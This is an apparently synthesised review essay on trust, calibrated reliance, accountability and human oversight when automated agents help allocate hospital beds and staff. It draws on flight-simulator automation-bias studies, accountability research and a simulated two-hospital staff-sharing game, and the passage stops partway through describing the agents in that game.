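# Trust, Accountability and Human Oversight When Automated Agents Help Allocate Hospital Care

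## What trust, reliance and accountability mean in hospital resource decisions

Hospitals and health insurers ration care every day because more patients could benefit from a bed, a nurse's time or an early examination than the system can serve at once. This rationing now involves automated agents, which are software that recommends, decides or acts in a task it shares with a person. An agent that only recommends is called a decision aid. People who work with automated agents sometimes follow them too readily and sometimes ignore them when they are right. Their response may also depend on whom they must answer to afterwards.

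In an invented but ordinary case, a charge nurse, who runs a unit for a shift, has one free intensive-care bed. A surgeon wants it for a patient coming out of a long operation, and the emergency department wants it for a patient with pneumonia whose breathing is getting worse. A program that estimates each patient's risk of dying ranks the surgical patient first. The nurse has looked at both charts and would have chosen the patient with pneumonia.

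Such choices are common. Orsini, Blaak and colleagues (2014) point out in *Triage of Patients Consulted for ICU Admission During Times of ICU-Bed Shortage* that demand for critical care often exceeds supply. In *Communication of bed allocation decisions in a critical care unit*, Cooper, Joglekar and colleagues (2005) studied an 18-bed unit in Toronto where the median number of occupied beds over four months was 18.

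Beds are only the most visible resource that hospitals and insurers allocate. A manager who moves a nurse from one ward to another allocates staff time, which, unlike a bed, can be divided among several patients. Emergency departments allocate places in a queue, where nobody is refused but some people wait longer than is safe. Insurers allocate days of rehabilitation after a hospital stay, often based on a forecast of how fast the patient will recover.

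Mistakes in all of these decisions are hard to see. Staff watch hour by hour over the patient who got the intensive care bed, while the patient they passed over goes to a ward, a recovery room or another hospital. If that patient gets worse two days later, few people will trace it back to the decision about the bed, and nobody can observe how the same patient would have fared in intensive care. Even a good outcome for the patient who got the bed is weak evidence that the decision was right, since that patient might have done well without it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies and found that many evaluations stop once the decision is made, and few track whether it changed treatment or harmed patients.

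Some allocation decisions may contain no mistake. *Who gets the last bed in the intensive care unit* (Scully, Goldberg and Sade, 2025) describes two cancer patients with nearly equal medical claims to one bed. Scully argues for one patient, Goldberg argues for the other, and Sade suggests that the unit's director might reasonably toss a coin.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much later work builds on, defines it as a person's expectation that an agent will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable to the result. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on an agent's recommendation or leaving a task to it, whether or not the person trusts it. In Lee and See's account, a person's beliefs about an agent shape their trust in it, trust shapes their intention to rely on it, and they act on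 that intention only if circumstances allow.

People sometimes rely on a program they don't trust. A charge nurse who doubts the ranking but has five minutes to fill a bed may simply take the name at the top. A nurse can also override a program, meaning decide against its recommendation, while still trusting it. For example, a nurse who has found the ranking sound for months may notice that it does not reflect a blood result from ten minutes ago, and give the bed to the patient in second place. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, list saving time, reducing workload and avoiding risk among the factors other than trust that drive reliance. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, make the stronger claim that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance.

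Experiments support this distinction, though they also show that trust and reliance are related. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between participants' scores on a trust scale and how often they followed the system's advice was 0.425, which accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation in their behaviour. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only a program's verdict, while the other half also saw which words had influenced it. Average trust was almost the same in the two groups (4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale). But when their first guess was wrong and the program's advice was correct, people who saw the highlighted words accepted the advice 39 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for the other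 group, a difference at the edge of statistical significance.

People who are inclined to trust automation can still be good at catching its failures. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4 per cent of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7 per cent. Questionnaires about trust may therefore not show how well people monitor a system, yet health research has relied on them. Of the 57 studies in Strong and colleagues' review that measured trust, 41 asked people to report it, 17 observed what people did, and only six checked whether trust matched the quality of the advice.

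Lee and See are mainly concerned with how well trust matches an agent's capability, which they call calibration. Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the agent can do, and it leads to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, for example, failed to notice a faulty navigation system for 24 hours and ran aground. Distrust falls short of the agent's capability and leads to disuse, as when some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

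Trust has to be calibrated in detail as well as on average. Lee and See describe trust as having poor resolution when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust, as when a nurse feels about equally sure of a ranking that is right 95 per cent of the time and one that is right 60 per cent of the time. They also ask for specificity. With functional specificity, the nurse might trust a program's estimate of the risk of death but doubt its estimate of length of stay. With temporal specificity, the nurse might trust the program less tonight because the link to the laboratory is down.

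Lee and See name three kinds of information that can support well-tuned trust: performance (what the agent does, and its record), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). In bed allocation, information about performance is scarce because the nurse rarely learns how a ranking turned out. Trust then has to depend on process, on purpose, or on what colleagues say about the program, and trust that rests on a single basis tends to be fragile. Purpose deserves more attention here than it usually gets. The program in the invented case estimates who is most likely to die, not who would gain most from the bed, and a nurse who does not know this will misread an accurate ranking.

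Calibrated trust differs from calibrated reliance, which means following the agent in the cases where it is right and not in the cases where it is wrong. A nurse may know that the agent is right in 80 cases out of 100 without knowing which 80. Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice.

Automation bias is one way people come to over-rely on a program. They use an automated cue instead of seeking and weighing information themselves, which can lead to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automation did not flag it. For example, nobody checks on a third patient who is deteriorating on a general ward because the program has not listed that patient. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction without checking it or despite evidence against it. For example, the nurse gives the bed to the surgical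 patient even though the chart shows that the patient is breathing comfortably without help.

### Responsibility, accountability and control

Responsibility is an obligation for a task or an outcome, and it exists whether or not anyone asks about it. Accountability is the expectation of having to explain or justify one's decisions to an audience, such as a manager, an expert, a court or a patient.

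In the Toronto unit, the person formally responsible for allocating beds was often not the one who decided. Hospital policy gave that authority only to the critical care physician. Cooper and colleagues interviewed 18 people there and found that surgeons and other doctors often went straight to the resource nurse, whose role resembles a charge nurse's, and that the nurse often settled the matter. One nurse described taking the bed of a patient who was away in the operating theatre, hoping the timings would work out, without really going through anybody. The physician was thus responsible for choices that someone else had made and that the physician had sometimes not heard about. Only clinical fellows, who are doctors in advanced training, described discussing a refusal with patients or families, and not all of them did so.

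Cooper and colleagues judged the unit by an ethical framework called accountability for reasonableness, which has four conditions: the reasons for rationing must be public, fair-minded people must be able to accept them as relevant, there must be a way to appeal, and somebody must enforce the other three conditions. Accountability here is a property of an institution's procedures. The psychological notion is narrower and concerns what one person expects at the moment of choosing. A hospital could publish excellent criteria even if none of its night nurses expect to hear about their bed decisions afterwards.

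Expecting to have to explain a decision can change which choice is prudent. If the manager only asks why the nurse departed from the ranking, following it is safe for the nurse, even if the nurse disagrees with it. A nurse who must explain the decision either way has more reason to read the charts. However, accountability improves judgement only under certain conditions.

Software also adds parties who influence the decision without having to answer for it. Thirteen of the papers in Strong and colleagues' review held that the clinician remains responsible. Two papers, either from that group or from related work, pointed to a tension in this position, because vendors, developers and workflow designers increasingly shape what the clinician sees and decides. The reviewers call this a mismatch between responsibility and control. They also found that researchers often discuss accountability but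 rarely test it, so much of the experimental evidence has to come from outside hospitals.

Human oversight means that a person monitors an automated agent and can correct, override or stop it. It helps only if that person has the means and the authority to step in. How much control the person has depends on how the work is divided. In supervisory control, the usual form, the automation does the task while the person watches and intervenes when it fails. In lateral control, the person and the agent each run part of the task as peers and trade resources or help. For example, a nurse might staff one ward while a scheduling program staffs another, and either could request a spare nurse from the other. *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination*, which covers decision systems in clinical settings, similarly distinguishes a human who acts as controller from one who acts as peer. It adds a third role,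 the mere recipient, who carries out what the algorithm has decided.

Under supervisory control, nurses show how much they rely on the program by accepting or overriding its recommendations. Under lateral control, the program may not make recommendations, so reliance means counting on it to send help when the ward needs it.

### Measuring calibrated reliance

When an AI makes recommendations, researchers can measure calibrated reliance directly if they know what the person would have done alone. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) uses the standard sequence, in which participants read a profile, commit to a prediction, see the AI's prediction and then decide again. Comparing the two decisions shows what the advice changed.

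Schemmer and colleagues built two measures on this sequence. Both exclude every case in which the person's first judgement agrees with the advice, because an unchanged answer could then reflect reliance on either the software or the person's own judgement, and researchers cannot tell which from the data.

- Relative AI reliance takes the cases with a wrong first judgement and right advice. It is the share of them in which the person switches to the advice.
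- Relative self-reliance takes the cases with a right first judgement and wrong advice. It is the share of them in which the person holds firm.

Each runs from 0 to 1. A low score on relative AI reliance means underreliance, and a low score on relative self-reliance means overreliance.

In a hypothetical example, a nurse decides in 100 cases whether a patient needs an intensive-care bed, once before and once after seeing the software's answer, and someone later establishes the right answer. The nurse's first judgement and the software are both right in 58 cases. Only the nurse is right in 12, only the software in 22, and neither in 8. Alone, the nurse would get 70 right and the software 80.

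The two disagree in 34 cases. Of the 22 in which the software is right, the nurse switches in 11, so relative AI reliance is 11/22, or 0.50. Of the 12 in which the nurse was right to begin with, the nurse holds firm in 9, so relative self-reliance is 9/12, or 0.75. If the nurse keeps the shared answer whenever the two agree, the number of right decisions is

58 + (22 × 0.50) + (12 × 0.75) = 78.

That is eight better than the nurse alone and two worse than following the software every time. Switching in all 22 cases where only the software was right, and holding firm in all 12 where only the nurse was right, would give 92. The remaining 8 are out of reach because both answers were wrong. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only when the person and the software together beat the better of the two working alone. The nurse's reliance fails that test because the software alone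 does better. Most of the loss comes from missed switches. Holding firm in all 12 cases would raise the total only to 81, and three more correct switches would do the same and still leave room to improve.

Suppose the hospital records only how often the final decision matched the software. It matched in 80 cases: the 66 in which the two agreed from the start, the 11 good switches and the 3 bad ones. A manager might take the other 20 cases, the overrides, as evidence that the nurse was exercising independent judgement, even though 11 of them were wrong. Oversight could also have been much better or much worse with the same 80 per cent agreement, depending on which 14 of the 34 disagreements the nurse gave way in.

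| What the nurse does | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Final agreement with software | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the software | 0.00 | 1.00 | 66 | 70 |
| Gives way 14 times, as badly as possible | 0.09 | 0.00 | 80 | 60 |
| Gives way 14 times, as in the example | 0.50 | 0.75 | 80 | 78 |
| Gives way 14 times, as well as possible | 0.64 | 1.00 | 80 | 84 |
| Discriminates perfectly | 1.00 | 1.00 | 88 | 92 |
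| Always follows the software | 1.00 | 0.00 | 100 | 80 |

A nurse who picked the 14 at random would average about 74 right decisions, so the judgement exercised in the example adds roughly four right decisions per hundred patients. The agreement rate does not measure this gain. A higher rate also does not always mean better decisions, because the best possible performance occurs at 88 per cent agreement, between ignoring the software and always following it.

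Schoeffer and colleagues prove the general point without using the person's first judgement. If software is right in 7 of 10 cases and a person follows it in 7 of 10, final accuracy can be anything from 40 to 100 per cent, depending on which recommendations the person follows. Counting how often people change their minds has the same defect. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines an agreement fraction and a "switch fraction" (the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the system's answer) alongside the two relative measures. Neither fraction accounts for who was right.

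Averaging relative AI reliance (accepting good advice) and relative self-reliance (resisting bad advice) could hide opposite changes in the two. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that only listed the factors behind the advice. They also lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation.

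People do not score high in practice. In the hotel-review experiment, relative self-reliance was around 0.7 in both groups, but relative AI reliance was below 0.4, and people were not significantly more accurate with the advice than without it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0 per cent of trials without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them.

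Researchers have not yet agreed on a common set of measures for appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used relative AI reliance and nine used relative self-reliance. Twenty of the 22 used lay participants or crowd workers, so how well nurses and doctors would score is largely unknown.

The measures are even harder to use in a hospital. They require people to make a first judgement before seeing the advice, but Schoeffer and colleagues note that many real decisions don't include this step. A nurse may sit down with the ranking already on the screen. Researchers could ask for a first judgement, but people might then cling to it. The measures also require a right answer, and it is seldom possible to know whether a patient passed over for a bed should have received it. Researchers can avoid both problems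 in a microworld, a simplified computer simulation of a work setting, where they control what people see and when, and can compute the consequences of each allocation.

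## Flight simulator experiments on accountability and automation errors

Psychologists tested accountability in simulated cockpits well before anyone tested it in a simulated hospital. During the 1990s Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues, working with NASA, asked whether people who expect to answer for their decisions make fewer omission and commission errors. *Automation and Accountability in a Low Fidelity Flight Task* (Heers, Marchioro and colleagues, 1994) is a one-page account of the group's early work. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues noted in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996) that accountability was known to weaken many biases in judgement, but that nobody had established how far this held when people perform a task.

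These experiments are only indirect evidence about hospital allocation, because the participants monitored instruments and did not ration anything. But they were among the first direct tests of whether accountability reduces automation bias, and the later hospital experiment on accountability builds on them. Errors are also easy to count in a simulator. Participants could check an aid that was sometimes wrong against instruments that were always correct, so the experimenters knew the correct response to every event. A charge nurse can check an aid only against a chart, which may be incomplete or out of date.

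### What an imperfect aid gains and loses

Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick first measured how many errors an aid causes when nobody mentions accountability, in an experiment Skitka describes in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving target lined up with a symbol for their aircraft, which took most of their attention. They also watched a map and gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 of these events over the eight flights.

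Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The experimenters warned them that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid missed six of the 100 events, which gave each student six chances to make an omission error. It gave wrong instructions on another six, which gave six chances to make a commission error. It was 94 per cent reliable in each respect and right on 88 events in total.

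Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without an aid missed 0.18. (Skitka's discussion section gives the aided students' accuracy on these events as 65 per cent, but 2.44 misses out of six implies 59 per cent.) The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although they could have caught the mistakes by checking the gauges or map. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and 23.1 per cent followed all six.

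Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the gap between aided and unaided students as a warning about cockpit design, although the aided students did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. Subtracting the events on which the aid was right from each total shows that the gain came from those events.

| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
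|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 12 on which the aid was wrong or silent | 5.64 | 11.83 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

With the aid, students gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events where it worked and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. They would have been better off without it if a mistake on one of those 12 events did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on one of the others. In a hospital the ratio could easily be higher, for example if the patients a program fails to flag are the unusual ones whose decline staff are least likely to expect.

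The aided students underestimated the aid's reliability, so too much trust does not explain these errors well. They thought it was about 81 per cent reliable in announcing events and 82 per cent reliable in its instructions, when the true figure for both was 94 per cent, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. Their sense of responsibility was more closely related to their errors. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and map made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). These correlations do not establish that feeling less responsible caused the errors, since some students may have said the aid was in charge because they had noticed that they followed it. Still, they suggest that making people feel accountable again could reduce errors.

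Simpler remedies had mixed results. In a second experiment, Skitka had 144 students fly alone or with a co-pilot, a second student who shared the monitoring and also did arithmetic problems. The pairs made no fewer errors than students flying alone. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen did not help either. Students told that they must verify every instruction followed an average of 3.31 of the six wrong ones, not significantly fewer than the 3.84 followed by students given ordinary training. Explaining how people over-rely on such aids and describing the two types of error lowered the average to 2.59 but did not reduce omissions.

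The students ordered to verify had a responsibility, but no reason to expect that anyone would ask them about it afterwards. Having a partner may not create this expectation either. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, points to social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone, and suggests that the computer may act as another group member onto which people can shift responsibility.

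### Making students answer for their decisions

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published their main experiment on accountability in 2000. Students again flew simulated flights with an imperfect aid, but some now expected to have to justify their performance. One group was accountable for overall performance, another for the accuracy of its decisions, and others for a narrower part of the job, such as tracking the target or responding quickly. A comparison group was not accountable for anything.

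Students held accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors, but accountability for tracking or speed did not have this benefit. This is consistent with people putting their effort into what they expect to be questioned about. A hospital that asks its nurses to explain only why a bed stood empty for an hour should not expect them to check the software's ranking more carefully.

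The researchers attributed omission errors to a lapse in vigilance, as students stopped scanning the gauges because the aid was supposed to do it. They attributed commission errors partly to students' failure to take other information into account and partly to their belief that the aid's judgement was better than their own. Accountability can plausibly counter all of these causes, since a person who expects to explain a decision has a reason to look at more evidence and weigh it. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), likewise found that people become complacent about automation when manual tasks compete with it for their attention. The joystick task competed for the students' attention in this way, as other tasks do for staff on a busy ward.

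A drop in omission and commission errors does not by itself show that students' reliance on the aid became better calibrated, because both errors are forms of overreliance. A student who became suspicious of everything the aid did would make fewer of both, but would also ignore correct instructions or respond to them late. Cummings reports that the accountable students also improved in overall task performance, which makes blanket suspicion a less likely explanation.

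However, participants in this simulator could easily check the aid against gauges that were never wrong. Unaided students in the baseline experiment got 84 per cent of events right using these gauges. A nurse who doubts a ranking has no perfect gauge to consult, so extra checking might lead the nurse to replace a sound recommendation with a worse judgement. The flight experiments could not detect this danger.

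In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017), 52 students searched a display for enemies and friendly forces in a simulated combat task. Each had help from an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time, and only some of the students were accountable. Students with the 60 per cent aid made more identification errors than those with the 80 per cent aid, but this difference disappeared among accountable students.

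Shah and Bliss conclude that accountability may protect people from an unreliable aid. That would be useful in a hospital, where staff often don't know how well a program works for their patients. However, the difference could also have disappeared because accountable students with the better aid did worse. If accountable students did do better with the 60 per cent aid, they might have ignored it rather than become better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The experiment was also small, with about 13 students for each combination of reliability and accountability if the groups were equal.

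When preparing the hospital experiment in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) found only these two published studies of accountability and automation, and identified two limits on applying them to hospitals. First, both studies put people in supervisory control, so they measured how well a person monitors an aid, not how well a person works with one as a peer. Second, in earlier accountability research the experimenter was present as an authority figure. People comply more when someone in authority is in the room, so part of the effect may come from being watched. A nurse on a night shift may expect to be questioned later, but has no manager present during the shift.

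### Professional pilots

The same research group also tested commercial pilots on simulated flights in modern cockpits with automated aids. Telling these pilots that they would be accountable made no significant difference to their performance. After seeing this result, the researchers sorted the pilots by how accountable they said they felt. Those who felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments and made fewer errors. Mosier and colleagues report the same pattern among students.

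This second result is a correlation, so it does not prove that accountability works. The experimenters randomly chose which pilots to tell that they would be accountable, so any difference between those groups would have come from the instruction or from chance, but they did not control which pilots felt accountable. Carefulness may lead a pilot both to feel accountable and to check the instruments, in which case making someone else feel accountable would achieve nothing. Pilots may also have described themselves as accountable because they had checked thoroughly. Researchers are also more likely to find a pattern by chance when they look for one after a planned comparison has failed.

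Airline pilots already answer to an employer and a regulator, so an experimenter's announcement that they are accountable may add little. The failed comparison therefore doesn't show that accountability is useless to professionals. Nurses and doctors resemble pilots in this respect more than they resemble students. Another form to sign may not change how a nurse treats a ranking if the nurse already expects to answer to a manager, a professional body and possibly a court.

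When the pilots later described their decisions, they tended to remember cues that they would have expected to see but that were absent. This is a problem for any accountability system that relies on interviews. A nurse who explains a bed decision two days later may sincerely describe a check that never took place, and the manager will be reassured. Records made at the time, such as a log of which charts the nurse opened, would help the manager test the account.

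### When accountability improves judgement

Accountability has mixed effects outside aviation too. In early experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, people who expected to justify their views gave less weight to whatever information came first, and were less quick to blame someone's character for behaviour that the situation explained. In other studies, accountability had no effect or made judgement worse. Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed this literature in 1999 and concluded that accountability is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking when people learn of it before they form an opinion, and when they expect to face an audience

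- whose own views they do not know,
- that cares about accuracy,
- that cares more about how they reached the decision than about one particular result,
- that is reasonably well informed, and
- that has a legitimate reason to ask.

When people learn of a review matters because they tend to defend decisions they have already made. If a nurse first hears of a review after filling the bed, the review can only prompt a justification. The audience's views matter because someone who knows what a manager wants to hear can say it, which takes less effort than thinking the case through.

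The condition concerns whether people know their audience's views. A nurse can know a manager well without knowing which of two patients the manager would have chosen, so the condition can hold even though, as Wilkins objects, people usually know their managers or voters.

The 1994 thesis *The social context of accountability* examined how knowing an audience's view affects people who must justify their judgments. In the experiment, 191 women rated an interviewer's performance. Some expected feedback on how they justified their ratings, and some expected a reward for accuracy. Half of the participants also learned that a supervisor had rated the interviewer poorly. Accountable raters who knew the supervisor's opinion gave harsher ratings, and the general level of their ratings was less accurate than that of the other groups, even when they were offered a reward for accuracy.

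People with professional experience can respond similarly. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to stress what was acceptable to the people they felt answerable to, rather than the most accurate information.

If hospital managers bought the program, praise it in meetings and ask questions only about overrides, a nurse can tell from the ranking on the screen which answer will please them. Accountability to those managers could then increase commission errors. The students in the flight simulator faced no such pressure, because the experimenters had told them that the aid made mistakes and that the gauges did not.

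### Answering for the process or for the result

Lerner and Tetlock's preference for an audience interested in process reflects a distinction made throughout this research. Under process accountability, people expect to justify how they reached a decision, as when a manager asks the nurse which charts were open and why they chose as they did. Under outcome accountability, they expect to answer only for how the decision turned out, as when a manager checks just the number of patients who died or came back to intensive care.

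The usual argument for process accountability is that outcomes depend partly on luck. A nurse can choose well and still lose the patient, and fear of being blamed for bad luck can make people anxious and stubborn. But most experiments supporting this view lasted a single session and used tasks with a known best method. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) tested this view over ten months in a forecasting tournament on world politics. They randomly assigned 1,850 people to process accountability, outcome accountability or an equal mix of both, and asked them up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date.

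All of these forecasters took the same training in good forecasting practice. Those under outcome accountability then received scores for accuracy alone, while those under process accountability received monthly scores for their method. Half of the process score was based on activity that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as how often forecasters updated their forecasts and how many news links they followed. The other half came from other forecasters, who rated how useful each person's written reasoning was and how well it applied the training.

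Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a forecast and what happened, and runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. Someone who gives an event a 75 per cent chance scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125 if it happens. When the researchers averaged the forecasts in each group, the scores were 0.28 for outcome accountability, 0.30 for the mixture and 0.33 for process accountability. Among individual forecasters, the outcome and process groups were about equally accurate on early questions in the tournament, but the outcome group was more accurate on later ones.

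Another group, which was not accountable at all, did worst, at 0.41. This is weaker evidence because Chang and colleagues recruited that group differently and gave it neither training nor feedback. The lack of training probably does not explain the gap, since outcome-accountable forecasters did equally well with or without it. The lack of feedback might, because people who never learn how their forecasts turned out have little chance to improve.

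Process accountability did have one advantage, in that explanations written under it influenced other forecasters more often. Readers changed their own forecasts 10.6 per cent of the time, compared with 8.2 per cent for explanations written under outcome accountability. These changes improved accuracy in 85 per cent of cases, whichever group had written the explanation. This might help on wards where one shift hands its decisions over to the next, even if writing an explanation does not improve the writer's own decisions.

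The tournament provides only weak support for judging nurses by results. Its forecasters learned about three times a month exactly how a question had turned out, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that such conditions favour learning from outcomes. Because nurses who allocate beds rarely get such feedback, a hospital has little choice but to ask about their process, so the choice of approved process matters. Chang and colleagues note that people held accountable for following guidelines tend to fall back on standard practice because it is easy to defend. Process accountability will therefore encourage nurses to do whatever is standard, whether that is accepting the ranking or reading both charts before looking at it.

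### Financial stakes and AI advice

Recent experiments with AI advisers have more often varied the display or participants' pay than accountability. Pay is a poor substitute. Participants who lose money for each mistake have a reason to be right, but nobody asks them to explain their decisions, and they have no audience to persuade or please.

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *Raising the Stakes*, tested the effect of financial pressure using Schemmer and colleagues' task of judging whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants judged 16 reviews, saw an AI's verdict on each and then judged again. One group expected a fixed payment. The other expected each wrong answer to reduce a bonus, by 80 cents from a possible two dollars on high-stakes reviews and by 10 cents from a possible dollar on low-stakes ones. The researchers chose reviews so that the AI was wrong on about half of them,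 and analysed the answers of 85 people.

On high-stakes reviews, people who stood to lose money switched to correct AI advice more often than people on fixed pay. They were no better at rejecting wrong advice, and on low-stakes reviews they were significantly worse at it. Overall accuracy was 49 per cent with the financial pressure and 48 per cent without, no better than chance. Accepting more correct advice is a fall in underreliance, though Haduong and Smith describe it in places as a fall in overreliance. The effects were very small. In a second experiment, which highlighted words to explain the AI's verdicts, the gain on high-stakes reviews was no longer significant, and people who stood to lose money were again worse than those on fixed pay at rejecting wrong advice on low-stakes reviews.

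The pressure to justify a decision can also vary within one job. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, use this variation to study whether managers' reliance on algorithms and on human advisers differs between running a business and reporting on it. This pressure is closer to accountability than a bonus is, although the two kinds of decision differ in other ways.

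Any test of accountability with an AI adviser would have to check whether people got better at telling right advice from wrong or only became more or less willing to follow it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* illustrates the difference with changes to the display. Between the first and fourth versions, the share of right advice that people followed rose from 67.8 to 77.4 per cent, but the share of wrong advice that they overrode fell from 43.8 to 35.4 per cent. People had mostly become more willing to agree with the AI. Accountability could have the opposite effect, leading people to reject more wrong advice but also more right advice, and a count of omission and commission errors would show only the improvement.

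## Sharing staff with an automated scheduler in a simulated hospital

Erin Chiou and her doctoral adviser John Lee, co-author of the 2004 review of trust in automation, wanted to study people who work alongside a machine and have to share resources with it, unlike the students in the flight simulators, who checked a machine's work. They built a microworld with two hospitals, one run by the participant and the other by an automated agent. Chiou (2016) describes it in her dissertation, *Human-Agent Cooperation to Support Resilience*. The later hospital experiment on accountability uses a version of the same microworld.

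### The rules of the game

Each hospital has six treatment rooms and starts with three nurses, two doctors, two surgeons and one waiting patient. Patients arrive at random and are equally likely to be type A, who need a doctor and a nurse, or type B, who need a surgeon and a nurse. The player clicks to put a patient in a room and then adds the staff. Treatment begins once everyone is there and takes 60 seconds. The player then clicks again to free the room and staff. Each treated patient scores one point.

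Each waiting room holds six patients, and the hospital turns away anyone who arrives when the room is full. Players can count their own waiting patients, but for the agent's hospital they see only a colour: green for one or two patients, yellow for three or four, and red for five or six.

A game lasts eight minutes, divided into five intervals of 96 seconds. Two patients arrive in a slow interval, five in a medium one and eight in a fast one. One hospital goes through medium, slow, medium, fast and medium intervals, while the other has the slow and fast intervals swapped. Each hospital is therefore busiest when the other is quietest, though nobody tells the players this.

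Nurses are usually the scarcest staff because every patient needs one. Three nurses can supply 3 × 96 = 288 seconds of care in an interval. The busy hospital, with eight patients, needs 480 seconds and is 192 short. The quiet one, with two patients, needs 120, so it has 168 to spare and could cover most of the gap by lending nurses.

Chiou used two versions of the game, and Wilkins later used a third. They differ mainly in how staff move between the hospitals.

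| | Chiou's request version | Chiou's giving version | Wilkins's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| How staff move | One side asks, the other accepts or refuses | Either side gives, and the receiver cannot refuse | Either side gives |
| Treatment time | 60 seconds | 60 seconds | 45 seconds for type A, 60 for type B |
| Length of a game | 8 minutes | 8 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Games per person, after practice | 4 | 2 | 1 |
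| Changes of pace | Every 96 seconds | Every 96 seconds | Every 4 minutes |
| Agent's sharing | Fixed rates, more or less cooperative | Fixed rates, more or less cooperative | Tit for tat: shares much as the player does |

The player and the agent each run a hospital and neither can overrule the other, so control is lateral. This exposes the player to a different risk from that of a nurse using a decision aid. A nurse who accepts a recommendation may be following bad advice, but can reject the next one. A player who gives a nurse away loses capacity at once, and whether the loan helps depends on what the agent does next. The agent may have no patient for the nurse, or may send no nurse back when the player gets busy. In the request version, the player gets a nurse back only by asking and having the agent agree, and in the giving version the player cannot ask.

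### When lending a nurse raises the joint total

Suppose just over 60 seconds remain, so each nurse can treat one more patient. Both hospitals have their starting staff, all free, and the few seconds spent clicking don't matter. The player has two waiting patients, one of each type, and the agent has six, three of each type.

If the player lends nothing, the player treats two patients and the agent treats three, for a joint total of five. The player's third nurse is idle. Lending that nurse lets the agent treat a fourth patient, because it has four doctors and surgeons but only three nurses. The last two rows of the table show a case where the player has three waiting patients and the agent has two.

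| Patients waiting (player, agent) | Player lends | Player treats | Agent treats | Joint total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6 | Nothing | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 2, 6 | One nurse | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 2, 6 | One doctor | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 2, 6 | Two nurses | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 3, 2 | Nothing | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 3, 2 | One nurse | 2 | 2 | 4 |

A loan changes the joint total by the number of extra patients the agent can treat, minus the number the player can no longer treat. Lending a second nurse lowers the total by one, because the agent has run out of doctors and surgeons and can't treat anyone extra, while the player treats one fewer patient. Lending a doctor doesn't help the agent treat more patients because it is short of nurses.

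If the game continues, the result also depends on whether the agent sends staff back when the player needs them. Suppose the player lends one nurse in the first case, which raises the joint total by one patient, and then gets busy while the agent's hospital goes quiet. If the agent returns the nurse after a minute, the joint total stays one higher. If it keeps the nurse idle, the player treats one fewer patient every minute. After one such minute the gain is gone, and after two the hospitals have treated one fewer patient in total than they would have without the loan.

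### Cooperative and uncooperative agents

Chiou ran two experiments with the request version, each with 36 people. She and Lee also published them as an article, *Cooperation in Human-Agent Systems to Support Resilience*. Each participant played two games with a cooperative agent and two with an uncooperative one, and half of them met the cooperative agent first. The agents differed in how they asked for staff and how they answered requests:

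- The cooperative agent asked only for staff that the player had available. It granted every request when it had one or two patients waiting, 75 per cent of requests when it had three or four, and 50 per cent when it had five or six.
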